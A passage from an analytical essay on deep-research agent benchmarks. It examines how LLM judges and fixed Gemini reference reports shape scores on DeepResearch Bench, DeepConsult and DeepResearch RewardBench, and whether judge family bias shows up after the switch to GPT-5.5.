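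Zhu and colleagues also tested the criteria directly by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible false ones and having the judge score both versions. The judge scored the original version higher in 93.9% of pairs when using the evidence-tree criteria and in 86.8% when using the search-based criteria. The reports came from the model trained on evidence-tree criteria, so they may have been more likely to contain the facts those criteria cover.

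A similar test of MindDR would need at least three runs of the report stage: one in which the judge sees only the criteria, one with Gemini's references and one with references from another developer's model. The 75-step runs in the DeepRubric experiment took about 400 GPU-hours each, and the entire MindDR pipeline took about 6,000, so a company could run this test. Counting temporal errors before and after each run would show whether training against Gemini's reports moves a policy towards Gemini's rate of 10.2%.

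## What leaderboards show once systems pass the reference

MindDR's score of 52.5 beats the references on DeepResearch Bench, which are still the Gemini reports from April 2025. More than a year of scores against these reports shows how well a fixed set of references works as agents improve.

### From just below 50 to 58

In June 2025, Du and colleagues reported a score of 48.88 for Gemini Deep Research, where 50 means parity with the reference. A score near 50 is expected because Gemini Deep Research also wrote the references. The small shortfall may be due to chance, or Du and colleagues may have selected references that were better than the product's usual reports. OpenAI's product scored 46.98, Perplexity's 42.25 and Grok's 40.24.

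The gaps between these scores are larger than they look. Du and colleagues tell readers to focus on rankings and proportions, and they compare scores of 45 and 50 to human scores of 90 and 100. But under their formula, a report that scores 45 has earned 82% as many marks as the reference, so the gap is nearly twice as wide as that comparison suggests.

Within a few months, other systems had passed the reference. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan et al., 2026) describes an agent from Alibaba that alternates between searching and revising its outline, then writes one section at a time from the evidence it has stored. It scored 50.80 with a Qwen model and 50.48 with Claude Sonnet 4, while Gemini had 49.71 on the leaderboard of 25 September 2025. WebWeaver's score was only 2–3% higher than the reference's, but the lead was steady, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three runs.

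RACE also leaves out citation accuracy, because its judge never receives the citations. The cited pages supported 92.1% of the cited statements in reports from WebWeaver's Claude version and 75.7% in those from its Qwen version, but the Qwen version scored slightly higher on RACE.

By mid-2026 the margins were much larger. Wizwand, a site that collects paper summaries, lists a score of 58.03 for the agent DuMate-DeepResearch. Even if the judge gave the agent's report a perfect ten, that score means it gave the reference only about 7.2, which is below the 8 to 10 range that RACE's scale calls excellent.

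Part of the rise in scores since 2025 could come from the judge giving the reference lower marks, because it marks the reference again each time it marks a report. The final score doesn't separate this effect from real improvement, but the benchmark's maintainers could check by comparing the reference's marks from 2025 with those from 2026.

### The change of judge

By May 2026 the benchmark's maintainers had replaced the original judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5.5, which *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) names as the official judge. But the references were still Gemini's reports from April 2025 when Meituan ran its evaluation in September, according to its *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026).

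The change ended the shared family between the judge and the reference, and it gave OpenAI's reports a judge from their own family. This makes it the nearest thing to a natural experiment on family preference in research reports. These are the scores of four products from 2025 before and after it:

| Product | Gemini judge, June 2025 paper | Gemini judge, September 2025 leaderboard | GPT-5.5 judge, September 2026 leaderboard |
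|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.88 | 49.71 | 49.98 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 46.45 | 47.84 |
| Perplexity | 42.25 | – | 43.05 |
| Grok | 40.24 | – | 41.22 |

If the Gemini judge had overrated its own family's writing, it would have marked both the reference and Gemini's competing reports too high. Gemini's score would then have stayed about right, while every other product's would have been too low. Switching to an unrelated judge should therefore leave Gemini's score roughly unchanged and raise the others. OpenAI's should rise most if GPT-5.5 favours its own family.

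Whether the gains suggest family preference depends on which earlier scores are the baseline. Compared with the June 2025 paper, all four products gained between 0.8 and 1.1 points, and Gemini gained the most, which does not suggest family preference. Compared with the September 2025 leaderboard, Gemini gained 0.27 points and OpenAI gained 1.39, as family preference would predict.

Gemini led OpenAI by 1.90 points in June 2025, 3.26 in September 2025 and 2.14 after GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini as the judge. The lead changed by 1.12 points when the judge changed, less than the 1.36 points it had moved while Gemini was still the judge. The leaderboard therefore can't be used to confirm a bias of about one point, which the judge would cause by giving the reference 0.4 marks too many. A bias of a whole mark would have moved the lead by about three points, and no change was that large. The order of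 the four products also stayed the same.

Between the two leaderboards, OpenAI's score rose by 2.96 points for insight and 1.59 for comprehensiveness, but by only 0.40 for readability. A preference for a familiar style would probably have raised readability most, so these gains don't point to one either. GPT-5.5 seems to rate the analysis in OpenAI's reports more highly than Gemini did. Its higher ratings may be correct, or it may favor reasoning from its own model family.

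Changing the judge may have affected more than the scoring. A new judge also writes new criteria and weights, and using a different model to strip the citations would change the text being judged. The judges also differ in leniency. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of 80 reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores averaged 4.4 points higher than GPT-5.5's. RACE's ratio cancels most of this difference, which may be why the scores moved by only about a point.

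On their project site, Du and colleagues report agreement with human experts only for judge models from 2025, so their figures don't show whether GPT-5.5 is a better or worse judge than Gemini.

The change also made published scores harder to compare. *AgentDisCo* (2026), another paper from May 2026, still used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. In October, *DiffResearch* (2026) reported a score of 48.03, ahead of OpenAI Deep Research's 46.45, which came from the old judge. If the 48.03 came from GPT-5.5, the right comparison is OpenAI Deep Research's 47.84 under that judge, and the lead shrinks from 1.58 points to 0.19.

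On 14 September 2026, the top five entries on the official leaderboard had scores between 54.32 and 55.99 under the new judge. If the reference gets 7.5 out of ten, that range covers about 0.6 marks, and the leader is less than half a mark from 10. In Meituan's own test, its LongCat-DeepResearch scored 55.25, which was 0.30 points ahead of ChatGPT's research product. The LongCat-DeepResearch technical report warns that such differences don't establish statistical significance. In WebWeaver's repeated runs, the standard deviation reached 0.8 points for the smaller models.

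The newer systems beat the reference mainly on content. LongCat-DeepResearch scored 56.48 for insight and 56.21 for comprehensiveness, but 49.96 for readability, so GPT-5.5 rated its reports no more readable than Gemini's from April 2025. LongCat's technical report says they can be lengthy, dense or repetitive.

### Wins against OpenAI's reports

DeepConsult, a benchmark of business and consulting questions, uses references from another company. A judge compares each report with one from OpenAI Deep Research and records a win, a tie or a loss, as in the training method of Lei and colleagues. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes it as a set of 102 questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. These are results from the *WebWeaver* and *AgentDisCo* papers, with a last column that counts a tie as half a win:

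| System | Win | Tie | Loss | Wins plus half of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebWeaver with Qwen | 67.7% | 15.9% | 16.4% | 75.7% |
| WebWeaver with Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.2% | 12.1% | 21.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 61.3% | 31.1% | 7.6% | 76.8% |
| AgentDisCo with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 37.5% | 9.2% | 72.0% |
| Claude Research | 25.0% | 38.9% | 36.1% | 44.4% |

WebWeaver has the highest win rate, but Gemini loses much less often and comes first when ties count as half. If a developer gave a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, Gemini's reports would therefore get the highest average reward. AgentDisCo's win rate is 14 points below WebWeaver's with Qwen, but the gap is less than 4 points in the last column.

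Gemini's reports beat OpenAI's about eight times as often as they lose, but lead by only two or three points on RACE. Counting wins and losses turns a small but regular advantage into a large ratio.

The judge is a Gemini model, so bias toward its own family could account for some of those wins. It probably doesn't account for all of them, since Gemini's 2025 reports also score above OpenAI's on RACE when GPT-5.5 is the judge. The Qwen version of WebWeaver, which isn't built on a Gemini model, did almost as well as Gemini.

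These figures also allow a rough estimate of how soon a win-or-loss reward saturates. If a policy won 61.3% of its comparisons on every question, as Gemini's product did on average, all eight rollouts in a group would win only 2% of the time. At WebWeaver's 67.7%, they would all win 4.4% of the time. So an agent can be clearly better than its reference while almost every group still contains both wins and losses to learn from.

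### Criteria from expert reports

DeepResearch Bench measures how a system compares with one Gemini report, but not how good that report is. DeepResearch Bench II, which Li and colleagues published in January 2026, can help judge its quality because the benchmark's criteria come from expert articles. Li and colleagues argue that some earlier benchmarks don't properly test whether a system can analyse evidence and write a coherent report, and that others use unsuitable criteria.

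The criteria cover information recall, analysis and presentation. A report meets a criterion only if it contains the required fact or inference, and any required figure must match explicitly. A system's score is the share of criteria its report meets, averaged over the tasks. The system may not consult the expert article behind the task. If the sentence that meets a criterion cites that article, the criterion scores −1 instead of 1, which lowers the score more than missing the criterion would.

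In January, the strongest systems met fewer than half of the criteria. The highest score on Mercor's leaderboard page is now 56.1% on the public tasks.

The maintainers also changed this benchmark's judge to GPT-5.5, which allows a second comparison, this time without a reference. Huang and colleagues reprint the recall scores from the original publication, and the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives the new ones. OpenAI's product fell from 39.98% to 38.05%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 39.09% to 36.58%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 34.91% to 34.28% and Perplexity's from 33.05% to 29.16%. The order stayed the same. OpenAI's lead grew slightly over one Gemini product and shrank over the other, so its product did not consistently gain under an OpenAI judge. Here too, the text changed along with the judge, because the new evaluation leaves out PDF-only reports and ignores embedded images.

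The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* also gives results on both benchmarks with the same GPT-5.5 judge. The first three rows are products from the official leaderboards. Meituan ran the other five systems itself, and some of those scores don't cover every task:

| System | DeepResearch Bench (RACE) | DeepResearch Bench II (criteria met) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 49.98 | 39.98% |
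| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.84 | 43.00% |
| Perplexity | 43.05 | 33.65% |
| Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.21 | 46.72% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.95 | 47.16% |
| Claude Deep Research with Claude Opus 5 | 53.43 | 48.18% |
| LongCat-2.0 with a simple search loop | 47.65 | 33.13% |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 55.25 | 51.35% |

The product that wrote RACE's references, shown in the first row, meets about 40% of the expert criteria and only 34% of those for information recall. The benchmarks use different tasks but cover the same 22 fields. A score of 50 on RACE therefore means matching a product that misses most of what an expert article contains.

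Some systems also compare differently on the two benchmarks. LongCat-2.0 with a simple search loop scores almost the same as OpenAI Deep Research on RACE but 10 points lower on the expert criteria. OpenAI Deep Research scores 2.1 points lower than Gemini's 2025 product on RACE but 3.0 points higher on the expert criteria.

The benchmarks disagree partly because they reward different qualities. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports beat OpenAI's on the criteria for analysis, by 49.1% to 46.4%, but lose on recall and presentation. RACE scores depth separately and often gives it a large weight, while most of the expert criteria seem to concern recall. The Gemini reference may also matter, because a judge that compares reports with a Gemini report may prefer those that cover the subject in the same way. Separating the two explanations would take a second run of RACE with references from another product.

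Gemini's newer product gains 6.7 points on the expert criteria over the 2025 version, but only 0.2 on RACE. ChatGPT's gains 4.2 on the expert criteria and 7.1 on RACE. GPT-5.5 judged all of these reports and may favour the newer GPT reports on RACE, where marks out of ten leave more room for a judge's taste than yes-or-no criteria do. But a Gemini judge also scored ChatGPT's reports higher. Meituan also ran ResearchRubrics, a benchmark with 2,593 expert-written criteria that is still judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. ChatGPT's reports scored 74.2 and Gemini's 64.9 on the same questions.

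Expert criteria share a weakness with checklists drawn from a model's report. Each task's expert criteria come from a single article, so a report gets no credit for good evidence missing from that article.

### RACE scores as correct answers

The origin of DeepResearch Bench's references becomes harder to see as other researchers reuse the benchmark. *VeriTrace* describes them as "expert reference reports", although Gemini wrote them. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses RACE's scores as the correct answers in a test of reward models, which are any models that supply the score in training, including language-model judges.

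They built the test in five steps:

1. They collected reports by research products and by ordinary models with web search, on tasks from DeepResearch Bench and from ResearcherBench, a benchmark on AI research.
2. They scored each report with its benchmark's own method. For DeepResearch Bench this was RACE with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. For ResearcherBench, OpenAI's o3-mini checked the reports against criteria that experts had designed.
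3. They grouped reports on the same question into sets of two, three or four, with the order of the scores as the correct ranking.
4. They kept only sets with reports of similar length (within 10%) and moderate score gaps (at most 10 points for RACE). For RACE, at least three of the four headings also had to agree with the overall order.
5. People with doctorates, or studying for one, compared the reports and removed the sets on which their judgment "diverged completely" from the AI's.

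The result is 160 pairs of reports, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. A reward model passes an item if it picks the highest-scoring report or, in the harder version, ranks the whole set correctly.

The best conventional reward model, trained to output a single number for a text, picked the right report in only 68.1% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Language models that compared the two reports directly did better, with 81.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 91.9% for GPT-4.1. When the language models scored each report separately, their accuracy on pairs fell by 24.8 percentage points on average. Qwen3-235B got only 52.5% right this way because many of its scores were tied at values such as 80 and 85. This confirms that the leniency that led Du and colleagues to add a reference also occurs with real research reports.

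The labels inherit several features of the original setup. On the DeepResearch Bench tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and scored the reports alongside a Gemini reference. A constant bonus for the reference would not change the order of the reports, but a preference for reports that resemble it would. The test would then count a reward model as wrong for not sharing that preference.

The human check removes only part of this problem. It drops only the sets on which people completely disagreed with the AI, so milder disagreements remain. The checkers' comparisons were "strictly grounded" in the existing criteria, so they were unlikely to object to the criteria themselves. The order within the remaining sets still comes from the AI's scores.

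Liu and colleagues give an example from the ResearcherBench tasks that shows how much the results depend on which report is labeled better. The question is about two ways of training small models, reinforcement learning and distillation (copying a larger model's output). One report covers the criteria about distillation and scores 0.556, while the other covers the evidence for reinforcement learning and scores 0.333. Three language models preferred the second report, and the test counts all three as wrong. That may be right, but each report covers only one side of the debate, and the criteria give the most weight to why distillation wins.

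Most of the recorded errors are of this kind. The team examined 52 cases in which at least two of three language models disagreed with the label. In 63.5% of them, the models had judged the reports on features outside the criteria. For the RACE tasks, this means the models disagreed with Gemini about what matters in a report, which isn't always a mistake.

The labels also probably don't depend heavily on Gemini. GPT-4.1's high score suggests that a judge from another company, comparing two reports directly, usually ranks them in the same order as the labels, though the filters had already removed many of the disputed cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as the judge that produced the RACE labels, has the highest average over all tasks, 78.9%, but an unrelated Qwen model reaches 77.8%. Separate results for the RACE and ResearcherBench tasks would show more clearly whether Gemini models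 have an advantage on labels that Gemini produced.

At least on the RACE tasks, a developer who picks a reward model by its score on this test is selecting for agreement with a Gemini judge that compared reports with Gemini references. Any preference those references gave the judge can still influence the policy through the labels, even though the policy is never given a reference from April 2025.
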